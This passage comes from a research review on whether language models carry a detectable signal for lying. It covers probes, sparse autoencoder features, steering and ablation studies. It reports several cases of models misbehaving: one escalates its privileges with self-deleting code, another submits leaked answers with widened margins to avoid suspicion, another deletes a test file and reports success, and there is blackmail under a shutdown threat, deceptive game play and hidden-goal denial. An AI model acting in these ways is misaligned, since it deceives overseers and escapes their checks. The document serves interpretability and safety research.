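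Probes transferred better from spontaneous to instructed deception than the other way around. A probe trained on spontaneous deception classified instructed deception with a balanced accuracy of 98%. The best probe trained on instructed deception reached 89% on spontaneous deception, not far below the 93% reached by a probe trained on spontaneous deception. One plausible reason for the asymmetry is that a probe trained on instructed lies can rely on traces of the instruction, which spontaneous lies don't have.

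The instructed directions worked better for steering. Adding the instructed fabrication direction raised the average fabrication score on spontaneous prompts from 6 to 85 out of 100, while adding the spontaneous direction raised it only to 46. Luikham also tested steering on cases where the model had fabricated without it. Subtracting the instructed direction made 97% of these replies honest, and subtracting the spontaneous direction made 86% honest. Random directions made 35% honest, so many of these fabrications were easy to disrupt.

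The directions that steered best came from the last token of the prompt, just before the model replies. The directions for instructed and spontaneous deception were almost at right angles at that position in the layer Luikham used for probing, with cosines of 0.05 and 0.01. If the same is true in the earlier layers where Luikham steered, two nearly unrelated changes to the activations can both make the model deceive. That would support the sceptics' view that deception does not begin in a single way, even though the deceptive replies themselves share a signal. The study covers only one model, and another model wrote the scenarios.

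### The same sentence as a lie and as the truth

A detector can appear to detect lies when it is detecting the words that liars tend to use. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test of this problem in *The Geometry of Lies*. They used Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest replies by four models, which other researchers released in 2025. Its seven datasets range from insider trading to a game in which the model has to be convincing.

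In the hardest dataset, the model has to say whether it knows the answers to dangerous questions, such as ones about biological weapons. When it lies, it nearly always denies knowing something that it has shown elsewhere it knows.

Al Zami and colleagues built their detectors without examples from the benchmark. They had each model play deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, and honest ones, such as a fact-checker. The difference between the average activations for the two groups is a "persona direction". An extended version included characters who falsely claim ignorance, along with honest counterparts. In Llama 3.3 70B, this extended version had a mean AUROC of 0.90 over five of the benchmark's datasets, compared with 0.78 for a standard probe at the same layer.

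On the dangerous questions alone, the extended direction scored an AUROC of 0.91, but a rule that calls every denial of knowledge a lie would do about as well without access to the model's activations. In this dataset, 125 of Llama's 139 lies were denials of knowledge, compared with only 135 of its 2,000 honest replies. The rule would therefore catch 90% of the lies and wrongly flag 7% of the honest replies, which gives an AUROC of (0.90 + 0.93) / 2, or about 0.92.

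To remove the clue, the researchers kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." Llama was lying in 78 of these and telling the truth in 112. A detector that depends only on the words of the reply gives all 190 the same score, so it can't distinguish the lies from the truthful replies.

The extended direction's AUROC fell to 0.72, and two other persona directions did about as well. Many random directions also scored above 0.5. They can do this because the lies and the honest denials answer different questions, and the activations at the reply still carry information about the question. Of 1,000 random directions, the top 2.5% scored 0.733 or more, and none of the three main persona directions reached that level in Llama. In Mistral, another of the four models, one of them did beat the random directions.

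Al Zami and colleagues then built a different detector, based on whether the model can answer a question. They wrote 60 questions that the model could certainly answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They put the same denial after every question and took the difference in average activations between the two sets. On the identical replies, this "knowledge direction" scored 0.79 in Llama and 0.84 in Mistral, clearly better than the random directions. It was only just better in Qwen and no better in Gemma, where they had only 34 lies to test.

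This is close to the bookkeeping example. The model's output denies knowledge, and the knowledge direction gives some indication that the model has it. A lie is the combination of the two, so looking for one doesn't require finding a unit for lying. The evidence is only suggestive, because unanswerable questions differ in many ways from answerable questions whose answers the model doesn't know.

Despite this result, persona directions may sometimes track more than words. On a separate set of labelled lies and honest answers from Llama, the extended direction scored 0.98. In Qwen, however, it failed almost completely, averaging 0.44 across that model's datasets, and the researchers could not explain why.

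### Training on many kinds of falsehood

The sceptics' case relies heavily on evidence that probes fail on new kinds of lies, and Cooney and colleagues added to it in June 2026. Across 31 models, their lie detectors did better on more capable models when a prompt induced the lie. But the detectors that used activations did much worse on models the team had trained to hide a belief.

Most of these probes were trained on a narrow set of examples, which may be why they failed. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tested this by training probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of examples. They looked only for statements that the model believes to be false, leaving aside intent. The transcript or common knowledge is enough to tell whether a statement in the training data is false.

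About three quarters of the transcripts end with a follow-up question, such as whether the assistant answered accurately. The first answer and the reply to the follow-up can each be honest or deceptive, so "Yes" is honest in some transcripts and a lie in others. This makes it harder for a probe to detect deception from the words alone.

The researchers then tested the probes on falsehoods that no reader could identify from the visible text. They used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. Seven came from Cooney and colleagues. The eighth steers business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs when they ask about renting computer chips.

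In one comparison, two of these models deny having a hidden goal that only one of them has, so one is lying and the other is telling the truth. With their private reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure, although the published sample denials are worded differently. The probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 99.5%. At a threshold set on the training data, it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

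This comparison is between different models making denials about the same subject. It complements the one in *The Geometry of Lies*, which compared identical words given in response to different questions. Differences between the models could in principle affect the scores, since the researchers trained these probes on the models' own activations. But the training transcripts were evenly split between falsehoods and honest statements and did not include the models' denials of hidden goals, so nothing in them would have trained a probe to treat one model's activations as the dishonest ones.

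Other comparisons were within a single model, between its denials of the goal it had and its denials of goals it didn't have. Across the eight models, the median AUROC was 0.91, and the probe caught a median of 40% of the lies while wrongly flagging 2% of the honest answers. This is good evidence of a shared signal, but the probe misses too many lies to be more than of limited use for detecting them.

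The probe did worst on a model trained to do badly at maths in English and deny it, with an AUROC of 0.63. When an example of the model's own bad maths came earlier in the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. Hollinsworth and colleagues think the model may not have believed it had the hidden goal until the example appeared. If so, the probe's failure supports Smith and colleagues' point that a model's beliefs depend on the context, but it doesn't show that the model's lies lack a common signal.

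### A common signal without a location

A single probe can detect several kinds of lie even if the model represents each kind separately. Suppose each of four kinds of lie shifts the activations by four standard deviations along its own direction, and the four directions are at right angles to one another. A probe made for one kind has an AUROC of 0.998 on that kind. A probe that points along the sum of the four directions picks up the full shift from each kind, but also the noise from all four directions, which doubles the noise (√4 = 2). It still has an AUROC of 0.92 on each kind.

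Such a probe would fail on a fifth kind, because that shift would be at right angles to everything it had learned. The tests on hidden goals therefore matter more than the size of the training set. The denials in those tests differed greatly from most of the training data, yet the probe still recognised many of them. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested answers by Chinese models to politically sensitive questions, and every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. The researchers made this test easier by keeping only the clearest lies and the clearest truthful answers. Even so, both results are hard to reconcile with the view that a model handles every kind of lie in a completely separate way.

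The results are much less informative about where the signal is. The main probe is a small neural network that reads six layers, from 30% to 90% of the way through the model, at every token of the last question and answer. The probe for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model has about 7.6 million parameters. Its success could come from anything within the region it reads.

Simpler probes narrow this down only slightly. An average of six linear probes, one per layer and reading a single token, had a median AUROC of 0.90 on the hidden goals, almost as good as the main probe. The signal is therefore fairly easy to read. But the probe would look the same whether the signal came from a single early component and stayed visible in every later layer, or from hundreds of neurons that each contributed a little.

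It is also unclear whether the model uses the signal when it lies. In the tests on hidden goals within a single model, the researchers added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" after the denial and read the activations there. The model's tendency to answer "No" to this question separated lies from honest denials about as well as the probe did, with a median AUROC of 0.91. The probe may therefore be reading a judgement that the model makes when asked, after it has lied. If so, one probe could detect lies that the model produces in different ways.

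The signal may not be permanent either. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to evade a readout of its internal knowledge.

All of this concerns false statements, but deception is broader than that. A seller who truthfully says that a car passed its last inspection, knowing that the gearbox has since failed, deceives the buyer without saying anything false. Much fraud works the same way. Hollinsworth and colleagues deliberately exclude such cases, and other research rarely covers them. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 deception benchmarks and found that all tested fabrication, nine tested omission, and only three touched on statements that are true but misleading. In one of the few direct tests, by Luikham, a probe trained to recognise types of instructed deception correctly labelled only 39% of spontaneous omissions.

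## Whether features labelled "deception" respond when a model lies

A probe for lies is trained on examples of lying, but a "deception" feature usually gets its label from the passages that activate it most. In ordinary text, those passages are mostly about people deceiving each other. The feature may therefore respond to text about deception but stay inactive when the model itself deceives.

### A game in which every model lied

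In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether features labelled "deception" respond when a model lies. They adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which a hidden minority tries to get its leader elected. The model receives an invented transcript of the first five rounds and part of the sixth. It plays the Fascist Leader, who is running for president, and wins if the other players elect it. Two of them demand to know whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist. The rules forbid lying in speeches but state that nobody enforces the ban.

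All 38 models the team tested lied at least once. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that it could lie because the system had no way of checking. All six models tested on a version that replaced the politics with snails and slugs also lied at least once.

Lying "at least once" is a weak test, though. The team ran between 2 and 30 trials per model, and Grok 3 lied in only 2 out of 10. The prompt also opens with an instruction to play ruthlessly to win, and bluffing is normal in this kind of game, so these lies are closer to requested lies than to unprompted ones. They still fit the working definition, because the prompt states the model's role and the model claims the opposite.

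The researchers then used Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders, to examine lies by Google's Gemma 2. They searched the features' automatic labels for words such as "deception" and "falsehood". Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions activated reliably.

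The secrecy feature may not work as a lie detector, because the whole game is about secret roles and the feature could well fire on an honest player's speech too. The experiment lacks a control game in which the model is a Liberal and truthfully says so. A feature for lying would fire when the Fascist Leader says "I am a Liberal" but not when a Liberal says it.

The other features' failure to respond is more informative, because a monitor that relied on them would have missed most of these lies, whatever the reason. Gemma may still have a feature that tracks lying, since the team checked only a handful of features from a dictionary of about 16,000. A search for "deception" would not have found a feature with an unhelpful label, or one that had absorbed this particular kind of lie.

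### A hundred features for deception and one for bananas

The team also tried to stop the lying by steering Llama 3.3 70B with a Goodfire dashboard that can set a feature anywhere from −1 to +1. They chose more than 100 features, including ones for deception, dishonesty, scheming and concealment, and played the snail version of the game.

Llama, the leader of the Slugs, kept lying that it was a Snail whether the feature "tactical deception and misdirection methods" was set to −1 or +1. The wording of the lie sometimes changed, and the reply sometimes became incoherent. By contrast, turning down a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning bananas.

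The bananas comparison shows that the dashboard worked, but it isn't very fair. Talk about bananas uses particular words, and turning down a feature that tracks the subject can suppress them. "I am a Snail" contains no word about deception. Turning down a feature for deception as a subject should make the model talk less about deception, but there is no reason to expect the model to confess as a result. A better comparison would be a feature for something the model does, such as refusing a request or flattering the user.

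DeLeeuw and colleagues list three exceptions in an appendix. Suppressing three features at once as far as possible occasionally prevented the lie, but made the replies badly incoherent. Turning up the feature labelled "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie in response to prompts that otherwise didn't make it lie. Turning up a feature for articles and linking words in formal declarations produced guilty admissions that resembled public apologies. The labels are therefore a poor guide to what these features do, since a feature for linking words can produce a confession when "tactical deception" can't.

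The researchers describe their results as preliminary. They had no budget for computing, lost some records when a hosting service closed, and ran too few trials for statistical tests on most models. They also point out that features for lying may be so closely tied to playing the game that suppressing them breaks the model's play. If so, some of the incoherent replies could hide a real effect on lying.

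### The same model on a test of truthfulness

A month later, Berg and colleagues reported a result that seems to suggest the opposite. They also steered Llama 3.3 70B with Goodfire's features, including one labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods". Besides asking the model about consciousness, they tested it on TruthfulQA, 817 questions designed to tempt people and models into repeating common misconceptions. The model's truthfulness score was 0.44 with the deception features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified. It scored higher with them suppressed in 28 of the 29 categories that the researchers could compare.

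Berg and colleagues suggest that the features may reflect honesty in general. But they give no score for the unsteered model, so it is unclear whether suppression made the model more truthful, amplification made it less truthful while suppression did nothing, or both made it less truthful. They also report no TruthfulQA scores for steering with random features, which would show how much damage steering does regardless of the features chosen.

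The scoring is also a problem. Another language model had to label each answer either truthful or deceptive, so honest mistakes count as deceptive, and incoherent answers have no category of their own.

On prompts that invited toxic replies, the average toxicity rating was also higher with the features amplified (2.05 out of 5) than with them suppressed (1.00). Ratings for violent and sexual content hardly differed. With 20 trials for each kind of prompt, this is weak evidence that the features affect more than honesty.

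### What could explain the difference

The two studies differ in several ways, and the task is probably the most important difference. The game's prompt gives the model a role, a goal and an instruction to win, and these remain when a researcher turns a feature down, whereas TruthfulQA gives the model no reason to lie.

A moderate effect could therefore be obvious on TruthfulQA but missed in the game. A rise from 0.20 to 0.44 roughly triples the odds of a truthful answer, from 0.25 to 0.79. Suppose Llama would admit its role in 1% of games with the features amplified. If suppressing the features tripled the odds, that would rise to about 3%, and a researcher who played ten games with them suppressed would still have about a 73% chance of seeing no honest answer.

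In the TruthfulQA test, Berg and colleagues also steered with two to four features together, at strengths between 0.4 and 0.6, whereas DeLeeuw and colleagues mostly changed one feature at a time, at strengths up to the dashboard's limit. If several features share part of their direction, steering with all of them pushes the model much further along the shared part than steering with one does. DeLeeuw and colleagues occasionally got honest replies when they suppressed three features together, which fits this explanation, but the incoherence makes those replies hard to interpret.

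Some of Berg and colleagues' features were about role-play, including one labelled "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". Amplifying it might lead the model to answer as somebody who believes that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, which would lower its TruthfulQA score without involving deception. Running TruthfulQA again without the role-play features would easily settle whether they affected the score.

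Even if suppressing the Gemma features does change the model's answers, that would not show that the features are active when the model gives false answers. Subtracting a feature's direction changes the model's activations whether or not the feature was active.

The results are compatible if the features mainly respond to deception as a topic, and steering them can make the model somewhat more or less likely to say false things, but the model doesn't normally use them to lie. This seems the most likely explanation, though the evidence for it is thin. A proper test would steer the same features at the same strengths in both tasks, with random features and an unsteered model as controls.

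### Insider trading and the vocabulary of finance

For fraud, the best evidence on labelled features comes from a second experiment by DeLeeuw and colleagues. They wrote 149 prompts based on an earlier study in which a simulated stock trader receives an illegal tip. They sorted the replies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model by whether it made the trade, found the trade but didn't make it, or refused. They then looked for the features whose average activity differed most between trades and refusals.

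When DeLeeuw and colleagues plotted each case by its feature activity, trades and refusals formed visibly separate clusters. This happened both with a labelled dictionary for an 8-billion-parameter Llama and with an unlabelled one for the 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers present this as a success for sparse autoencoders, in contrast to their result in the game.

The labels of the most discriminating features suggest that these features can be used to detect trading, but not to determine whether a trade is fraudulent. The labels were "Quantity fields in structured data", "Securities market regulation", "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". A model that places an order has to specify how many shares to buy, and a model that refuses is likely to mention the law. A legal trade would also involve quantities and transactions.

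The comparison could hardly have found a feature for fraud, because the groups differ in what the model did as well as in whether the action was wrong. Legal trades would make a better comparison. The model could place an identical order in two versions, acting on a tip from a newspaper in one and from a company insider in the other. A feature that fired only on the insider trades would be worth investigating, though researchers would still have to check that it wasn't just responding to the word "confidential".

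Making the trade is also a different act from lying about it. In the original study, the trader deceived its manager after the trade by concealing the tip. A feature that responds to the trade could be inactive during the cover-up, and vice versa.

### How to try to refute a label

Researchers have run this sort of check on features for reasoning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, starts with features that are more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary text and tries to show that they track something simpler.

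The researchers inserted a few words associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of the features fired. For each feature that did not fire, another language model wrote text without reasoning that activated the feature, and it paraphrased passages of reasoning so that they no longer activated it. Steering with the features had very little effect on benchmark scores.

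The paper's explanation is that reasoning takes many forms but is accompanied by a few stable phrases. An autoencoder that must describe activations with a small number of features may therefore keep the phrases and lose the variation. This should affect lying at least as much, because lies can be about anything, while stories about lies often repeat words such as "secret", "trick" and "betrayed".

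The same tests would be easy to run on a "deception" feature. A researcher could insert "cover story" into a recipe to see whether the feature fires, and rewrite a con artist's pitch without suspicious words to see whether the feature stops firing. The researcher would also need to run the same-sentence test described earlier, with one honest version and one lie. A feature that failed all three tests could still help find texts about deception.

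A label can correctly describe what activates a feature but be wrong about what the feature does. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Purvi Goel and colleagues describe two features that fire on the word "green" and make green-related words more likely. When they asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature did matter when the model had to give the colour's numerical code.

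They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. Only one feature in each group had a steering effect on a given prompt, and they asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. On a scale where 0 means always ranking the right feature first and 0.5 is guessing, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated each feature most. Adding the words that each feature promotes and the later features it connects to improved the score to 0.355. Ordinary labels rest mainly on the activating texts, which predicted a feature's effect barely better than guessing in this small test.

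One experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5 raises a problem similar to the one with deception. Researchers found several features that seemed to represent desperation and amplified each in a test where the model learns that an engineer will shut it down and is having an affair. Only one feature made the model resort to blackmail. Its connections led to features for acting on desperation, while those of the other candidates led to features for discussing it. The researchers describe this work as preliminary, and because they amplified the features, it doesn't show that this one drives blackmail under normal conditions. But it suggests that a model can have separate features with almost the same label for describing a state and acting on it.

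### Concealment during real misbehaviour

The strongest evidence that deception-related features can respond to a model's own behavior comes from Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the new model's abilities and risks. The card examines what happened inside early versions of the model when they misbehaved.

Anthropic identified features for concepts such as deception and cheating, and used them to help choose training transcripts to review. It flagged transcripts on which a feature's peak activity was in the top 1% of a comparison set. Many of these were uninteresting, because the features also responded when the model was merely reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. Anthropic used Claude to sort the transcripts and discard those groups before people reviewed the most worrying ones.

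In one real episode, the model lacked permission to edit some files. It inserted code into a configuration file so that the code would run with privileges the model was not supposed to have. The code was designed to remove itself afterwards, and a comment gave a harmless reason for the removal. A feature for concealed or deceptive actions fired as the model wrote the line that triggered the exploit, and features for strategic manipulation fired during the clean-up.

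In another episode, the model had instructions not to read database records that contained the answer to its task, but it ran too broad a search and accidentally retrieved the answer. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active. The model then submitted the leaked figure with a deliberately widened margin of error, while features for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active.

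The timing in the second case is good evidence that the features responded to what the model was doing, since the subject of the task stayed the same. But the model was also reasoning in writing about how to look "tight but not implausibly tight", and in the first case it had called its method "sneaky". The features may have responded partly to these words, which a human reader could have spotted too.

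A third episode shows the opposite problem, in which features would have raised a false alarm for deception. A safety filter stopped the model from adding a setting that would switch off permission checks. The model agreed with the block, then left the setting out of the script and wrote a comment saying that the user should add it when starting the program. Features for evasion and secrecy fired, although according to Anthropic nothing in the text referred to either. But the comment openly explains the workaround, and another reading of the activations suggested that the model considered it legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked getting around a check, but did not show that the model thought this was wrong.

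Anthropic does not report switching these features off to see whether the cover-ups stopped, but it did run steering experiments on other misconduct. When the model was searching for login credentials, strongly amplifying a feature for unsafe and risky code made it refuse to continue. Suppressing the feature also reduced the searching, because the model no longer considered doing so. The feature seems to represent both the risky act and the fact that it is bad, so amplifying it can either prompt the act or discourage it.

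Later models gave similar signals. *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* (2026) is a blogger's account of the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days after the Mythos card. It reports that a feature for "framing, spin, and deceptive misrepresentation" fired when the model gave in to a user who wrongly insisted that its answer was incorrect, and when a prompt told the model to pose as a different one. Giving in is a lie only if the model still represented its original answer as true, and posing as another model may be closer to acting. The feature still responded to the model's own behaviour, which the Gemma features mostly did not.

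Features that represent something other than deception can also affect honesty. When Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.7's internal representation of being tested, the model deceived somewhat more often, and in some transcripts it invented data or claimed to be human. A search limited to the word "deception" would have missed this representation.

### Reading activations in plain language

For the Mythos episodes, Anthropic compared the features with a newer tool that doesn't need a dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it works. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives a single activation vector h and writes a few sentences about it. A second, shortened copy receives only those sentences and tries to produce the original vector. Training adjusts both to reduce the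 error

|h − ĥ|²

where ĥ is the reconstructed vector. If the sentences leave out something important, the reconstruction suffers. The trained versions recovered 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

This objective doesn't require the sentences to be true. The researchers first trained the verbalizer on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a model would be thinking about at a given point in a text, so the verbalizer learned early on to write plausible accounts. It often invents details, such as a quotation that isn't in the prompt. General themes are more reliable than specifics, and claims are more reliable when they recur at several neighbouring tokens.

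The verbalizer has picked up apparent concealment that the model didn't mention. Mythos Preview had instructions to complete a task without macros, which are small programs that automate steps. It used them anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script, which served no purpose there. The verbalizer described the line as a trick to mislead an automated checker, although the model's written reasoning never mentioned a checker.

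In another task, the model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify, then reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbalizer referred to grading at about 10% of tokens. A sparse autoencoder feature for self-aware rule-breaking also fired, but Anthropic found no feature for awareness of a grader and suspects its dictionary was too small to contain one. Anthropic didn't test whether the hidden thoughts about grading influenced the model in either case.

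Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a calculation tool that they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, and descriptions at earlier tokens suggested that the model had already worked out 491. The researchers traced the answer to sparse autoencoder features and found that one for numbers ending in 91 influenced it more than one for numbers ending in 92. They concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch but had probably not planned to deceive anyone. A monitor that only searched the descriptions for "deception" would have wrongly flagged the answer.

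They also compared the tools in an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Other researchers had trained this model to exploit the biases of reward models, which score answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents had to find the cause of its odd behaviour. Some succeeded with the verbalizer, without access to the training data, but sparse autoencoders did not reliably help the agents.

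The verbalizer had an advantage because it started as a copy of the model under investigation, with the same knowledge. Its success also depended on the layer. A version trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model named individual biases but never the reward model. Similarly, the sparse autoencoder had a feature for adding chocolate to recipes, one of the biases, but none for the idea that the reward model was biased.

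## Whether removing a few units stops the lying

Turning down features labelled "deception" mostly failed to stop Llama from lying about being a Snail, but researchers had chosen those features by their labels. A researcher can instead choose units by their effect, switching off parts of the model until the lying stops. If those units are reserved for deception, the model should still answer questions correctly, follow instructions and understand a crime novel with them off.

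Several teams have found small sets of attention heads whose removal or replacement makes a model less likely to lie or misbehave. It is much less clear that any of these heads are reserved for lying, because researchers have run only narrow tests of what else the heads do.

### Twelve heads in Llama

Haoran Huan and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University report the best-known result in *Can LLMs Lie?*. They told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to lie in answer to questions with one-word answers, such as the capital of Australia. They used questions on which the model almost always lied when told to (a probability above 0.9) and rarely made mistakes otherwise (below 0.1). The model has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. When the researchers switched off 12 of them and told the model to lie, it gave wrong answers only about as often as it did without that instruction.

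There are more than 10²⁷ ways to choose 12 heads from 1,024, so the researchers used a greedy search. They found the head whose removal reduced lying the most, kept it off, then found the head that reduced lying the most when removed along with the first, and so on. Choosing 12 heads this way means comparing about 12,200 sets.

The score counted any answer except the correct one as a lie, so a model that produced gibberish after losing the heads would have been scored as lying every time. General damage alone therefore can't explain the result, because the model still had to retrieve and output the correct answer, "Canberra".

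The researchers also looked at where the lie forms. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at earlier layers to show which word each layer would predict. In a chat model, a few fixed template tokens between the question and the reply mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's. In one example, the late layers predicted "Canberra" at the question mark. At one of the template tokens they predicted several wrong cities, including Sydney and Perth, and by the last template token they predicted Melbourne.

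Huan and colleagues switched off the feed-forward layers at the template tokens, five at a time. Doing this in the first half of the network often made the model tell the truth. It had much less effect on honest answers. Around layers 10 to 12, information about the subject of the question and about words such as "lie" and "deceive" moves into the template tokens. The result passes to the last token around layer 13. Huan and colleagues describe the template tokens as a scratchpad for lying. They found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-7B, a few layers later.

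They report that removing heads also works for longer replies, and give one example. When told to make up an answer about who Jeff Bezos is, the intact model described him as a line cook from New Orleans known for his jambalaya. With 20 heads removed, it answered that he had founded Amazon. This example shows that the effect can extend beyond one-word answers, but not how often it does.

### Lying or obeying an instruction to lie

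The heads may simply carry the instruction to lie, in which case the model without them would answer as if it had never been given that instruction. When the researchers tested individual heads in layers 13 and 15, only a few had much effect. The location of these layers fits this explanation, because both come just after the ones in which the template tokens take in the word "lie".

The comparison with honest answers can't rule out that the 12 heads carry instructions of many kinds, because the honest prompts contained no instruction to change the answer. A better comparison would use the prompt "Name the largest city instead of the capital". The model should say "Sydney", which would be a lie in the original experiment but is correct here. If it said "Canberra" with the 12 heads turned off, the heads would be carrying more than instructions to lie. If it still said "Sydney", the case for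 heads specific to lying would be much stronger.

The paper's tests of other abilities and of lies told without an explicit instruction to lie used steering rather than removing heads, so they don't show what the model loses when the 12 heads are removed. Steering Llama towards honesty lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 61.3% to 59.7%. Steering also made a simulated salesperson more honest but reduced its sales somewhat.

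Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, studied unprompted deception. They put four reasoning models in five situations where deception gives an advantage, including the card game Bluff, a used-car sale and a salary negotiation. The rules of each situation determined whether a reply was deceptive. In Bluff, for example, a claim was deceptive if it did not match the cards played.

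To find where a model commits itself to deceiving, the researchers stopped its written reasoning after a given sentence and generated 50 continuations. They called a sentence a commitment if adding it raised the share of deceptive continuations by more than 30 percentage points. They then compared it with an honest sentence that the model could have written at the same point. They replaced the activity of selected attention heads during the deceptive sentence with their activity during the honest one, and measured how much less likely the deceptive sentence became.

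The researchers selected the heads using only Bluff, one of the five situations. The sets ranged from 8 heads in a Llama model (0.8% of its heads) to 128 in GPT-OSS-20B (8.3%). In the other four situations, replacing these heads' activity with activity from the matching honest sentence reduced the average probability of each token in the deceptive sentence by 31% to 77%, depending on the model. Replacing the activity of random sets of heads usually reduced it by less than 15%, though by about 27% in GPT-OSS-20B. Using activity from unrelated deceptive sentences as the replacement also had less effect.

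The model was not instructed to lie, so these heads can't merely be carrying such an instruction, but they could be carrying decisions in general. The honest sentence usually commits the model to a different action, so the swap replaces one plan with another. Swapping activity between two honest plans, such as opening a salary negotiation with a high or a moderate request, would show whether the heads matter just as much without deception.

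The effect on behaviour was also smaller than the change in token probabilities would imply. Halving the probability of each token makes a 14-token sentence about 16,000 times less likely, but the model can still deceive using different words. When the researchers steered one Qwen model with a direction taken from its selected heads, the share of deceptive continuations fell only from 63.0% to 51.9%. They steered for only 50 tokens, after which the model could return to deception, so stronger steering might reduce it further.

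### Neurons that predict wrong answers

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons associated with hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers. They asked six models each trivia question ten times. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without admitting ignorance.

For each neuron, they measured the size of what it adds to the residual stream relative to the total output of its layer:

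contribution = |av| / |h|

Here av is the vector that the neuron adds, and h is the sum of these vectors over all the neurons in the layer. The researchers averaged this quantity over the words that contained the answer. They then trained a classifier to recognise wrong answers, with a penalty that forced it to ignore nearly all the neurons. The H-neurons are the ones that counted towards "wrong" in this classifier.

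The H-neurons make up between 0.001% and 0.035% of a model's neurons. In Llama-3.3-70B, that is roughly two dozen out of 2.3 million. A classifier using only these neurons identified wrong answers to new trivia questions with 82.7% accuracy. One using the same number of random neurons scored 68.4%, so much of the information is available almost anywhere in the network. The H-neurons also did better than random ones on biomedical questions. On questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine, accuracy was 96.7% in this model but 43.1% in Llama-3.1-8B, which is worse than guessing.

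The researchers then multiplied the H-neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, such as cats having feathers, and misleading information in the prompt. The models also became more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected, and to help with harmful requests. In some models, the frequency of these behaviors rose and fell as the factor increased, perhaps because activations three times their normal size are unlike anything in training.

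Gao and colleagues conclude that these neurons promote compliance, the habit of giving people what they ask for, and that hallucination is one result. The test with objections supports this conclusion over the narrower idea that the neurons just make a model answer when it should refuse, because the model answers either way in that test. But neurons that promote such a broad habit look less like neurons reserved for hallucination.

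H-neurons are even less likely to be neurons for lying. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times in neutral conditions is probably mistaken or guessing, and neither is lying. Giving in to an objection is closer to lying. To connect H-neurons with lying, researchers would have to check whether the neurons respond when a model deliberately gives a wrong answer to a question it can answer correctly.

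Good trivia scores after suppression are also partly a result of how the team chose the neurons. The team set the strength of the classifier's penalty partly by checking how well the model still answered trivia questions with the selected neurons suppressed, which favoured sets that could be suppressed without much harm.

### Models that turn bad after narrow training

Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or risky financial advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It seems a promising case for finding a small set of units responsible for the bad behavior, because researchers can compare the model with a copy from before the training.

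*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its honesty score on MASK, a test of lying under pressure, from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering with an honesty direction from the original model more than reversed the fall in honesty. The lying is therefore only part of a wider change, and a unit that controls that change need not be specific to deception.

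In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers compared sparse autoencoder features before and after such training. They found several "misaligned persona" features, which seem to represent kinds of character. A feature for a toxic persona controlled the misalignment most strongly and could predict whether a model would show it. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* partly replicates this in two smaller models, with features for villains and gaslighting (making people doubt their own memory or judgement).

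A unit for a toxic persona covers more than deception. A model playing a villain may lie because villains do, and may insult people for the same reason. Suppressing that character could reduce the lying but still leave the model able to lie in its ordinary character.

The search could also have missed important features. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) explain in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* that the earlier work tested only the features whose activity differed most between the two models. A feature equally active in both models would not have been tested, even if the bad behaviour depended on it.

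Later work found that some features become less active during the harmful training. According to OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, reactivating some of them made misaligned models behave well again. But when researchers suppressed these features in the original model, many of the ones that had worked best caused little misbehaviour. Reactivating a feature can therefore correct a behaviour even if losing that feature didn't cause it.

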